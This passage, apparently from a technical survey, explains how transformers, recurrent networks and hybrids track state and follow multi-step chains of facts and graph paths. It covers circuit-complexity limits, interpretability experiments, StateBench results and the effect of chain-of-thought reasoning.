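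The rules work very well. The model's top prediction is an illegal move in about 0.01% of cases, although a program that implemented Othello exactly would never make such an error. The circuit theorems do not apply here, because every Othello game ends within 60 moves. The case supports the explanation that models use heuristics that work on common inputs. It also shows that being able to read and edit the board inside a model is weak evidence that the model has a general procedure for updating it.

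### How a language model looks up a value

Unlike Othello-GPT, which learned one game from many examples, a pretrained language model has to track people and objects that first appear in the prompt. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how three models do this in short stories about two characters. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

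The process relies on ordering IDs, which are labels that record whether a character, object or drink came first or second. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, it has four steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at "Bob" and "bottle" contain labels for "first", and those at "Carla" and "cup" contain labels for "second".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" contains copies of the labels for Carla and the cup, together with a label of its own, "second drink".
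3. The model copies the labels for the character and object in the question to the final token. Attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves the label "second drink", which the final token holds in layers 34 to 52.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses this label to find the second drink and copies the word "coffee" to the final token.

Prakash and colleagues call these retrievals lookbacks. The model puts one copy of a label next to information it may use later and another at the token where it uses that information. The two copies then produce a high attention score.

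The best evidence comes from an activation-patching experiment in which the predicted answer is wrong for both stories. In the second story, Carla and her cup come first, Bob and his bottle come second, and both drinks are new. The answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the vector at the final token from the second story into the run on the first. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", as it would if the vector held the word itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story. At those layers, the vector must therefore have held something like "first drink" rather than the answer itself, and the model then looked up that drink in the original story.

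When the story adds that Bob can see Carla's actions, the model uses a third lookback. A label for this relation appears at that sentence in layers 10 to 23. Between layers 24 and 31, the model uses the label at the question tokens to retrieve information about Carla, and then includes what she did in Bob's beliefs. The exact content of this information is less certain, because an experiment with only two characters cannot distinguish several possibilities.

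Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results provide little evidence about its errors. The stories are also easy in terms of circuit complexity. Each container receives its contents once and nothing changes afterwards, so two lookups are enough however long the story is. A fixed number of layers can perform both lookups, so the task does not conflict with the TC0 limit.

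### Variables that refer to other variables

Programs often require several lookups in a row. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on programs of 17 lines. Each line except the last assigned a variable either a digit or another variable, and the last line asked for the value of one variable. The answer was up to four assignments away, and other chains of assignments served as distractors. For example, the lines

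b = 8
q = b
z = q

require three steps to find the value of z.

The model learned in three phases. At first it learned only that the answer was a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model began answering with the digit in the first line or sometimes the second. This heuristic often worked because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. In the third phase, accuracy rose above 99.9% for chains of all four lengths.

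To trace how the final model works, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the chain, saved the resulting activations and patched them into the original run. In programs that the heuristic could not solve, the digit moved along the chain from the "8" to the "b" in the second line, then to the "q" in the third, and finally to the end of the question. Different attention heads carried out different steps, mostly in layers 6 to 9, although one head took part in two steps. The vectors stored digits and variable names in separate parts. Swapping only the digit part changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name part did so in 87%.

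The model kept the heuristic after it learned the general method. If the answer was in the first line, the model tended to send it straight to the end of the program in an early layer. High accuracy can therefore come from a mixture of methods, and a test with many easy programs would mostly measure the heuristic.

A model that follows the chain one assignment at a time uses roughly one layer per step. A 12-layer model can follow four steps this way, but it could not follow hundreds unless it also learned to combine steps in pairs.

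Swaps make lookup harder because they change bindings that the model has already stored. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes one possibility, a global update, in which the model writes the complete new state immediately after the swap. Alternatively, the model could leave the old bindings in place and apply the swap only when a question is about one of the objects. The second method takes little computation for a single swap. After a long series, however, the model would face the sequential problem again, because it would have to trace the object back through every swap that moved it.

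### Four kinds of assignment

These examples suggest asking which kinds of update a task contains, not just whether it involves state tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four levels of state tracking and introduces StateBench, which has test problems for each level. The levels differ in which simple parts from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem they allow, and each includes all the previous ones.

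| Level | Typical line of code | What determines the value of x |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Constant assignment ("r-trivial") | let x = 4 | The only assignment to x |
| 2. Overwriting ("aperiodic") | x = 2 | The most recent assignment to x |
| 3. Updating from the old value ("soluble") | x = x + 5 | The last constant assigned to x and every change since |
| 4. Swapping ("general finite") | x, y = y, x | The path of the value through all the swaps, in order |

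The lookback stories belong to the first level and S5 belongs to the fourth. If TC0 ≠ NC1, only the fourth level contains problems outside TC0.

At the third level, each new value depends on the old one, but a model can add up the changes in any order. Suppose x counts modulo 5 and starts at 0, and the program adds 3, 1, 3 and 4. Three attention heads count the additions of 1, 3 and 4 separately. The total is 1×1 + 2×3 + 1×4 = 11, which is 1 modulo 5. The construction in the paper first reduces each count modulo 5 to keep the numbers small. It needs eight layers for each counter with a prime modulus and one layer for each memory cell that holds the last value written. The number of layers does not grow with the number of updates.

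This proof covers transformers with log precision and average hard attention. It is unknown whether transformers with log precision and softmax attention can solve every problem in the third level, but the TC0 limit does not rule out any problem in that level.

Under the more restrictive assumption that every number has fixed precision except those inside the attention sum, transformers can solve only some of the problems in the second level. These are the same problems that counting programs can solve, and the theory of transformers as counting programs predicted small models' performance best in the comparison by Altabaa and colleagues. Many researchers think this theory describes what transformers can learn to do on inputs longer than those in training. If so, transformers should fail on long inputs even for problems much simpler than S5.

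### Gated DeltaNet and Olmo Hybrid

Recurrent layers provide a way around the limit for the fourth level. Gated DeltaNet extends DeltaNet, the recurrent network that Siems and colleagues trained to follow swaps, with a factor α between 0 and 1 that lets old information in the state matrix H fade:

new H = α (I − β k kᵀ) H + β k vᵀ

As before, k selects what to change, β sets the strength of the change, and v is the new content. With α = 1, β = 1 and k selecting the row for x, the update is an ordinary assignment that erases the old value of x and writes v in its place. With v = 0 and the k given earlier for a swap, β = 2 swaps the values of x = 4 and y = 10, whereas β = 1 replaces both with their average, 7, which makes the two variables indistinguishable.

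The problems a Gated DeltaNet can solve therefore depend on the range allowed for β. With β up to 2, it can solve all four levels, even with fixed precision. Merrill and colleagues note that the versions in Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 limit β to 1. These restricted models can solve every problem in the second level, and a surprising construction shows that they can also solve some in the third. With β = 1 and exact arithmetic, applying the same update twice has the same effect as applying it once, so repeating an update cannot make the network alternate between two states. If the arithmetic rounds to multiples of 1/25, however, one update changes the vector (9/25, 8/25) to (10/25, 7/25) and the next application changes it back, so the vector shows whether the network has received an even or odd number of symbols.

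A recurrent network's state has a fixed size, so it cannot hold an arbitrarily long list, whereas attention can look up any item in the input. Hybrid models use both kinds of layer. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, with β up to 2. It is otherwise close to Olmo 3, a transformer from the same institute, which makes the two unusually easy to compare.

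Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can also solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. In one example, a program contains a long list of bits and five variables that store positions in the list. The program swaps the variables' values many times, and the model must then output the bit at the position stored in variable a. The recurrent layers can track the swaps, and attention can then read the bit. A purely recurrent network cannot store the list, and a transformer cannot track the swaps at every length if TC0 ≠ NC1.

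Small models trained on these tasks behaved largely as the theory predicts. The transformer's accuracy at following swaps fell quickly, while the recurrent network and the hybrid stayed near 100%. With β limited to 1, the recurrent network scored 21% after 64 updates, close to the 20% expected from guessing. At looking up one of 128 bits, the unrestricted recurrent network scored only 68%, while the other two models were near 100%. On the combined task, only the hybrid with β up to 2 remained accurate at every length tested.

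### Small models trained on StateBench

StateBench generates all four levels of each problem from the same sequence of swaps mixed with assignments of new constants. To produce an easier version, the generator replaces each swap with a suitable addition, the value that the swap would have copied, or a constant that never changes. All four versions have the same number of variables and assignments, so these do not explain differences in accuracy between levels. Every problem comes with one correct and four incorrect final states.

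The paper's main training experiment used models with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested on sequences of up to 64,000. The models included transformers with and without explicit information about position, recurrent networks, and hybrids.

The transformers learned the first two levels well at training lengths. Beyond those lengths, those without position information failed immediately, and the others became less accurate at roughly ten times the training length. The transformers did not fully learn the fourth level even at training lengths. The Gated DeltaNets and hybrids were accurate or nearly accurate on the first three levels up to 64,000 updates. On the fourth, the networks with β up to 2 remained accurate to roughly ten times the training length, while those with β limited to 1 became less accurate as soon as sequences exceeded the training length.

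The results support the theory for swaps, where transformers are expected to struggle and recurrent networks with the wider range of β are expected to do better. But the theory doesn't explain every failure, because in two cases training found a weaker solution than the architecture allows. Even fixed-precision transformers can solve the first level at every length, yet the trained ones failed on long inputs. The recurrent networks can solve the fourth level at every length but did not learn to do so.

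The two sets of experiments also disagree about recurrent networks with β limited to 1. These networks were close to guessing after 64 updates in the tests by Merrill and colleagues, but they learned StateBench's fourth level at the training lengths, which went up to 256. This may be because each swap in StateBench is written as three assignments through a temporary variable, and new constants are mixed in. Assigning a new constant makes that variable's earlier history irrelevant, so many problems may require the model to follow far fewer swaps than their length suggests.

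### Pretrained models on StateBench

Pretrained models did worse than the small models trained on the task. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, both with 7 billion parameters, handled the first level well and reached about 90% on the second, with lower accuracy on longer sequences. On the fourth level, every open pretrained model tested did no better than guessing at any length.

That includes sequences of about ten updates, for which four rounds of pairing are enough, so a shortage of layers is not a plausible explanation. The architecture is not a plausible explanation either. Olmo Hybrid can express a solution for every length but still performed no better than guessing, apparently because its pretraining did not produce one.

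The wording of the problem also made a large difference. StateBench presents the same updates in six forms, including program code, spreadsheet instructions, people moving between rooms, and "magic numbers" hidden in a longer text, as in the existing RULER test. Pretrained models, particularly small ones, did much better on the RULER form than on the spreadsheet form. Some small models were nearly perfect at the first level in one form and close to guessing in the other. A model with a general procedure for following assignments should not depend so heavily on how the values are presented. The reported scores are generous because each model's score comes from the form on which it did best.

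The paper also tested four recent commercial models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These models had to write the final state instead of choosing from five options. They performed strongly on the first two levels at all lengths. On the third and fourth levels, their accuracy fell to chance when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Based on the benchmark's statistics, each update appears to take 12 to 27 tokens, so inputs of that length contain between several hundred and about 5,000 updates.

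*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* calls these models reasoning models but gives neither a reasoning setting nor a limit on output tokens, so it is unclear how much they could write before they answered. The result therefore does not measure what they can do in a single pass. If they wrote out intermediate states, the TC0 limit did not apply to the whole computation, and they may have failed because errors accumulated. A model that updates the state correctly 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake has less than a 1% chance of making 5,000 updates without an error.

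Even if the models answered in a single pass, the limit does not explain the results. The third level lies inside TC0, so the limit gives no reason to expect the models to fail there and succeed on the second. For the fourth level, the limit rules out a transformer that works at every length, but combining 5,000 updates in pairs takes only 13 rounds.

Sensitivity, which also helps explain why transformers struggle to learn parity, fits the pattern better than the boundary of TC0 does. StateBench measures sensitivity as the proportion of steps at which a change to a variable could alter the final result. The median is 0.08 for both of the first two levels, 0.76 for the third and 0.75 for the fourth. The commercial models succeed on the first two levels and fail on the last two. The TC0 boundary lies between the third and fourth levels, where their performance shows no comparable drop.

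This correlation across four kinds of problem does not establish a cause. In the first two levels, a single line of the program contains the answer, so the model needs only one successful lookup. In the other two, it has to combine information from many lines. High sensitivity largely coincides with the need to combine many updates, and the experiment does not separate the two. Within the fourth level, however, more sensitive problems were also harder for the small trained models. Presenting the less sensitive examples first during training made little difference.

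### What real programs require

The paper also tested whether difficult updates occur outside artificial tests by measuring the sensitivity of programs in CruxEval, a collection of short Python functions with inputs and outputs. Many programs had either very low or very high sensitivity, with fewer in between. Real code therefore contains a substantial number of programs in which most steps matter.

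High sensitivity does not show that the programs contain S5. A loop that adds 1 to a counter has high sensitivity because a change at any step alters the total, but a threshold circuit can count the steps in parallel. Since the third and fourth levels have almost the same median sensitivity, the measure cannot distinguish a program full of counters from one full of swaps. There is still little evidence that ordinary code often goes beyond TC0.

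A comparison of Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, a transformer, also suggests that difficult state tracking is not important in ordinary code, since the hybrid had no clear advantage on a group of coding tests. It scored 17.1 against the transformer's 19.6 after the first stage of training, and 32.9 against 32.1 after the next. Its larger gains were elsewhere. It needed 49% fewer training tokens to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and it scored 76.9 against 70.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens when both models used the same method of extending the context. Merrill and colleagues argue that a more expressive model can learn more of the many small tasks contained in its training text. That may be right, but the benchmark gains do not show that state tracking was responsible.

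Siems and colleagues identify another difficulty, which the four levels do not cover. A reader of real code often does not know which update took place. A program may swap two variables only if a random number is below one half, or it may depend on a file or an outside service that the model cannot access. A model may also skip a loop that takes a lot of computation and estimate its effect, or have to work backwards from an output to an input. In such cases, the model needs to track how likely each possible state is.

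Suppose a list contains a and b in that order, and the program swaps them with probability one half. The probabilities of the original and swapped orders go from (1, 0) to (½, ½). If the program then prints the first item and it is a, the reader can exclude the swapped order. This leaves (½, 0), which the reader has to rescale to (1, 0). A purely linear update cannot rescale, so after 20 repetitions the remaining number is about one millionth and may round to zero. Siems and colleagues prove that these numbers shrink exponentially when a linear recurrent network represents the probabilities in the natural way. Recurrent layers that follow known swaps perfectly can therefore still lose track of a program whose updates are partly hidden.

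## Following chains of facts and paths in graphs

The question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" has the same structure as a program in which one variable refers to another. The second lookup depends on the result of the first, which is Texas. Each step also depends on the one before when following family trees, road maps and chains of logical implications, all of which are graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges that connect some of them. The graph connectivity problem is to decide whether a path of edges leads from one given vertex to another.

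Connectivity lies outside TC0 under a standard conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal explain that it is complete for the problems a computer can solve with logarithmic memory, so TC0 circuits that could solve it could solve all of those problems. Those problems include all of NC1, so, as with linear equations, the limit follows if TC0 is smaller than NC1 and could hold even if the two turned out to be equal.

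Chains with a fixed number of steps are much easier. Like the stories about who filled which cup, they lie inside TC0, so the TC0 limit cannot explain why a language model gets a two-step question wrong. Other theorems do apply to short chains, but they set a minimum size for a model that can solve the problem rather than placing the problem outside a complexity class. Some of these theorems need no unproved assumption.

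### What it costs to compose two functions

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit of this kind for a single attention layer. The prompt contains n sentences such as "the mother of John is Helen", then n sentences such as "Helen is a doctor", and ends with a question about the profession of John's mother. The model has to compose two functions, one from people to mothers and one from mothers to professions.

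The proof involves three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace only needs to send "Helen". Faye does not know which mother matters, so she has to send her entire list, which takes n log2 n bits if there are n possible professions.

The same limit applies to an attention layer. At the question token, each head computes a ratio of two sums over all tokens. For a head of dimension d, Faye's sentences contribute d numbers to the numerator and one to the denominator. With H heads and p bits per number, the layer receives at most H(d + 1)p bits about the professions. If this is less than n log2 n, two different lists of professions must produce the same message, and the layer gives a wrong answer for at least one of them.

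For a layer with 64 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, H(d + 1)p is 132,096 bits, and the theorem starts to apply at about 10,000 names per list. With 20,000 names per list, the theorem implies that the layer gets at least 18% of questions wrong, averaged over all possible lists.

Real prompts can be that long, but real language models have more than one layer. With two layers, the question token can receive "Helen" in the first layer and use it to look up the profession in the second. Peng and colleagues also prove a limit for any number of layers, but that result depends on an unproved assumption about computer memory, which they compare to P ≠ NP.

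Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for several layers that needs no such assumption. It covers models in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, as in language models. The prompt lists the functions in the reverse of the order in which the model needs them, and the question at the end contains an extra input for each later step. Because the positions that hold the functions come before the question, they cannot combine the functions in advance without preparing for every possible question. A model with L layers fails at this task with L functions if the prompt has at least

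(Hdp)^(16^L)

tokens. One more layer makes the task easy, even for a small model.

The theorem applies only to prompts far longer than any that a real model will receive, so it does not predict errors in practice. For the layer size used above, the formula gives a prompt of about 10^1310 tokens for a model with two layers. Even for a toy model with one head of dimension 4 and 4-bit numbers, it gives about 10^308 tokens. The theorem is important because it shows, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that a reasonable increase in width cannot always make up for one missing layer.

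The same applies to a later extension to hybrid models. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that L − 1 full-attention layers cannot compose L functions in this way, even when each is followed by 2^(3L²) linear-attention layers (a kind of recurrent layer). Its hard prompts may have up to (Hdp)^(4·16^L) tokens.

### Doubling the reach with each layer

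Longer chains do not need one layer per step. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, show this for a task in which every hop is a lookup in the text that the model has just read. To make one hop from a letter, the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the same letter and moves to the letter after it. Their example is the string

b a e b c a b e b d e a

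The final letter is a. The previous a is in sixth place and b follows it, so one hop leads to the b in seventh place. The last b before that is in fourth place and c follows it, so two hops lead to c.

A transformer can compute the result of k hops with ⌊log2 k⌋ + 2 layers. The first two layers link every position to the one a single hop away. In each further layer, every position reads the link stored at the position it points to, which doubles the number of hops its own link covers. Thirty-two layers are therefore enough for about two billion hops, far more than any current context window can hold.

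Sanford and colleagues also argue that depth has to grow in proportion to log k unless the model is very wide. This result is conditional on the assumption that many computers working in parallel, each with limited memory, need about log N rounds of communication to distinguish one ring of N vertices from two rings of N/2.

Merrill and Sabharwal use the same idea for connectivity. Their construction keeps a table that records, for every pair of vertices, whether a path of limited length leads from one to the other. The table starts with single edges. In each round, the model checks whether recorded paths connect the pair through some third vertex, which doubles the permitted length. A round takes two layers and everything else takes 18, so a graph with n vertices needs 18 + 2⌈log2 n⌉ layers. A model with 32 layers can therefore handle graphs of up to 128 vertices, and one with 80 layers can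 handle about 2.1 billion. The paper's corollary gives about half as many in each case because it uses a looser estimate for the rounding.

The construction needs n² tokens to describe a graph of n vertices and another n³ blank tokens to work in. A graph of 128 vertices needs about 2.1 million blank tokens, and a context window of 256,000 tokens fits a graph of at most 63 vertices. Some of the construction's attention heads also read from later positions, which is not possible in language models. Merrill and Sabharwal trained no models on graphs, so the depth figures show only that a lack of layers does not rule out solving connectivity at these sizes.

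### Chains of facts in a model's weights

The doubling method needs the whole graph in the prompt, where each vertex or edge has its own position, so the model can process them in parallel. Facts learned in training have no such positions. To find the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the model has to retrieve John Lennon from its weights before it can retrieve Yoko Ono. The only obvious way to skip a step is to have learned the combined fact directly.

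That possibility makes correct answers to two-hop questions hard to interpret. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono often appear in the same texts, so a model could answer correctly by association. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built a set of 82,020 two-hop questions and tried to remove such cases. They gave each model shortened versions of a question, such as "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model still answered "Yoko Ono", they dropped the question for that model.

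They then looked for the intermediate answer inside six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They did this without training a probe, by copying a vector from the original run into a second prompt that led the model to describe what the vector represented. If the model wrote "John Lennon", they concluded that the vector represented him. In questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the intermediate answer appeared at the end of the phrase describing it, such as "the performer of Imagine", in 49% of cases, and it first appeared in layer 8 of 40 on average. The final answer appeared at the last token in 71% of cases, first in layer 17 on average. Each hop therefore takes several layers, and the second usually follows the first.

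Biran and colleagues suggest that the second hop sometimes fails because it starts too late. A model may store the fact about Lennon's spouse in its early layers, which have already run by the time it retrieves Lennon. To test this, they took questions where a model answered each hop correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong. They copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue. In up to 66% of these cases, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer.

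This supports their explanation, but the figure is generous because they tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any of them worked. The timing of the first hop is weaker evidence, since it came later in the failed cases for four of the six models but slightly earlier for the other two. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also questions whether hops generally follow the order of the layers, and tests this with up to four hops.

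Reusing the same layers should help if the problem is that a fact is available in the wrong layers, so *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a looped transformer. The layers that retrieve the first fact run again to retrieve the second, and training encourages them to represent people and places in the same format each time.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives more direct evidence that a model uses the intermediate answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used association as well as the two-step route.

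The researchers then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", which has no association with Sacramento, so the model must have looked up the capital of whichever state the features represented. Swapping in features for Georgia or British Columbia gave "Atlanta" and "Victoria". This is strong evidence that the model took two steps on this prompt, but it does not show how often the model does so in general.

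In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to measure how often a model that knows two facts can combine them without writing the intermediate answer. To rule out shortcuts, they kept only questions whose first and last items never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, and excluded questions where a model could guess the answer from the wording alone. They tested 41 models on the 7,232 questions that remained. By the same standards, 85% of the questions in an earlier test set were open to shortcuts.

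The results depended on what linked the two facts. When the link was a country, as in the national anthem of the country where a university is located, the best models answered about 80% of questions correctly. When the link was a year, as in the Nobel laureate from the year of someone's birth, they answered only about 6% correctly. Traces of the intermediate answer also appeared more often inside the models on the types of question they did well on. The country figure is based on only 166 questions, since nearly all the others use a year as the link. Even so, depth cannot explain a gap this large, because both types need two lookups.

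Newer models do better on the difficult kind of link. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning...* (2026). Many of his questions link facts through a number, such as one that asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Few people would ever write that Tesla's age at death equals radon's atomic number, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the combination. Answering immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro 60% and 34%. On four-hop questions, every model was close to chance.

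These scores fit a process that retrieves one fact after another, with a high risk of failure at each step, though they do not show what happens inside the models. A model that could double the number of hops it had followed with each round would need only one more round for four hops than for two.

### Paths through a graph in the prompt

For graphs in the prompt, researchers can rule out memorized answers much more easily, by generating a new graph for every question. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings of 100 letters from an alphabet of four, with up to 16 hops. The strings were new throughout training. The error rates of their narrower models follow the predicted depth closely:

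| Layers | 1 hop | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 14% | 42% | 66% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 15% | 46% | 71% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 22% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 41% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 6.2% |

Each extra layer roughly doubles the number of hops a model can handle. With four letters, random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, so the two-layer model was barely better than chance at 16 hops. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer, but added more parameters.

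Attention patterns suggest that the models learned the doubling method. In the six-layer model, the clearest heads in the second layer attended to the position one hop away. On the 16-hop task, heads reached up to three hops in the fourth layer, five in the fifth and nine in the sixth. This is nearly the predicted rate of growth, though not in exact powers of two. The deeper heads of a four-layer model that failed at 16 hops showed no such clear pattern. Sanford and colleagues compared attention with the correct intermediate positions but did not alter activations, so this evidence is weaker than a patching experiment would provide.

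In a different task, a model learned to move one step per layer. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf, using a prompt that listed the edges in random order. The model was right on 99.7% of trees not in its training data, and there are far too many possible trees for it to have memorized the answers.

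The model worked backwards from the leaf. In a tree, every vertex except the root has exactly one parent, so only one path leads up from the leaf. An early layer stored each vertex's parent next to it, and each later layer climbed one edge. Six layers were not enough for the longest paths, so the model also started climbing from other vertices at the same time. It kept these partial paths at tokens it did not otherwise need and joined them near the end. Brinkmann and colleagues confirmed this account with probes and activation patching. The model therefore mixed the two strategies by running several sequential climbs in parallel.

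Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained transformers to choose the next vertex on a path to a goal in a graph. In most random graphs, a model can find the right vertex by looking only a step or two ahead. Models trained on such graphs failed when they had to look further, so the researchers generated examples that required short and long searches equally often. Small transformers could then learn the task.

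Saparov and colleagues traced which attention operations affected the model's output. They found that the model kept, for every vertex at once, a set of the vertices reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets, so the reach could grow exponentially with depth, as in the construction by Merrill and Sabharwal. However, the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and larger models did not solve this. Training may therefore fail to find this merging method even when the model has enough layers for the graph.

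### One hop per iteration

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compares looped and ordinary transformers on the simplest kind of path. Each prompt lists, in shuffled order, the edges of a new random ring of 16 numbered vertices, then gives a starting vertex and a number of hops from 1 to 15. There are about 1.3 trillion possible rings and training used 12 million prompts, so a model cannot succeed by memorizing rings.

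The looped model had a block of four layers that ran eight times. The ordinary model had 32 separate layers, and so the same depth but eight times as many parameters. The table shows how many of five training runs learned all 15 hop counts at each learning rate, which controls how much training changes the weights at each step:

| Learning rate | Looped model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
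| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary model succeeds at the middle rate, so its architecture can express a solution. Looping mainly makes that solution easier to find. Neither model did well on rings of 32 vertices. The ordinary one never learned more than one hop, and the looped one learned six hops in one of three runs.

To see how the models solved the task, Sesodia and colleagues trained a probe to detect each vertex of the path in the vector just before the answer. In the looped model, the vertices appeared in order, about one per iteration. A model with a two-layer block and 16 iterations also made about one hop per iteration in two of three runs, and finished an eight-hop path with iterations to spare. A model with an eight-layer block and only four iterations made several hops per iteration. Training adapts the number of hops per iteration to the number of iterations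 available, so the loop has no fixed speed, and its reach does not double with each iteration.

In the ordinary model, by contrast, the probes on four-hop paths found only the starting vertex in the first 25 layers, then all four later vertices between layers 26 and 30. The probes read only one position, so they would miss any combining of edges at the positions where the prompt lists them. The earlier layers may therefore have done much of the path-following at other positions, even though the results look like one hop per layer at the very end.

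Activation patching shows that the looped model uses the information at that position. Sesodia and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same ring but different starting vertices, and copied the vectors at the end of the second prompt into its run on the first. In two of three training runs, the model always gave the second prompt's answer when the vectors were copied after the second iteration or later. In the third, it did so only from the sixth iteration on.

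The vectors copied in that experiment might also contain the original starting point, so the result does not prove that the model simply continues from its current vertex. In a stricter test, the researcher copies the model's state after three hops on one ring into a run on a different ring. If the model simply continues from its current vertex, it should make the remaining hops on the second ring. Only one of five runs did this, and none did for the model with 16 iterations. The evidence that the model passes through the vertices in order is therefore stronger than the evidence that its state works like a simple pointer.

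All of these models trained on a single kind of puzzle. Models with general pretraining do much worse at moderate scale, even when both facts are in the prompt. One test in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives the birth years of three people, states that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of one of these others. No transformer, recurrent network or hybrid with eight billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, reliably beat the one-third accuracy of guessing among the three years, and different wordings did not help.

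This failure cannot come from a lack of depth, because the question needs only two lookups. Prakash and colleagues traced lookbacks in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which show that a larger pretrained model can perform two lookups in a story. Training data is a likely reason for the difference between the pretrained models and the small ones. A model trained only on shuffled rings must learn to follow edges to reduce its errors much, but a model trained on ordinary text can improve in many other ways first.

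## Writing out intermediate steps

A model that cannot combine two facts or two permutations in a single pass can often do so if it first writes down an intermediate result. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, could reliably combine two permutations only when it wrote out its steps. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. The TC0 limit applies to each token of the chain, but not to the chain as a whole.

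### Why the single-pass limit no longer applies

When a model writes a result as a token and reads it back, it can apply all its layers to that result again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore apply up to 80,000 layers in sequence. If the number of tokens it writes grows with the length of the input, the depth of the whole computation is no longer constant.

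A token carries little information, at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. But the order of five objects needs only seven. Take the eight swaps that a single pass can combine in three rounds of pairing. If the moves are at positions 1 to 8 and a marker at position 9 ends the input, the model can write the order after each swap:

| Pass | Token the model has just read | Positions to swap | Order it writes |
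|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | End marker (position 9) | 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 | BACDE (10) | 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| 3 | BCADE (11) | 3 and 4 | BCDAE |
| 4 | BCDAE (12) | 4 and 5 | BCDEA |
| 5 | BCDEA (13) | 1 and 3 | DCBEA |
| 6 | DCBEA (14) | 2 and 5 | DABEC |
| 7 | DABEC (15) | 1 and 4 | EABDC |
| 8 | EABDC (16) | 3 and 5 | EACDB |

On each pass, the model looks up the next move and applies it to the order it has just written. There are 120 orders and 10 possible swaps, so a feedforward block can store every case in a table of 1,200 entries. Each additional move takes another pass, but the number of layers is the same for 8 moves or 8,000, whereas pairing needs more layers each time the number of moves doubles.

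Written steps also give a model more to learn from during training, so better results with them do not prove that the extra passes matter. To separate the two effects, Li, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on S5 sequences under three conditions. The first group learned only from the final answer. The second also learned from the correct partial result after every move, but could not read earlier results back. The third wrote the partial results and read them. Only the third group learned the task well. Accuracy in the other two mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. Writing the steps helped most in models with few layers. In other experiments, deeper transformers learned to compose dozens of permutations in one pass, so these failures do not establish a fixed limit.

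### What more steps make possible

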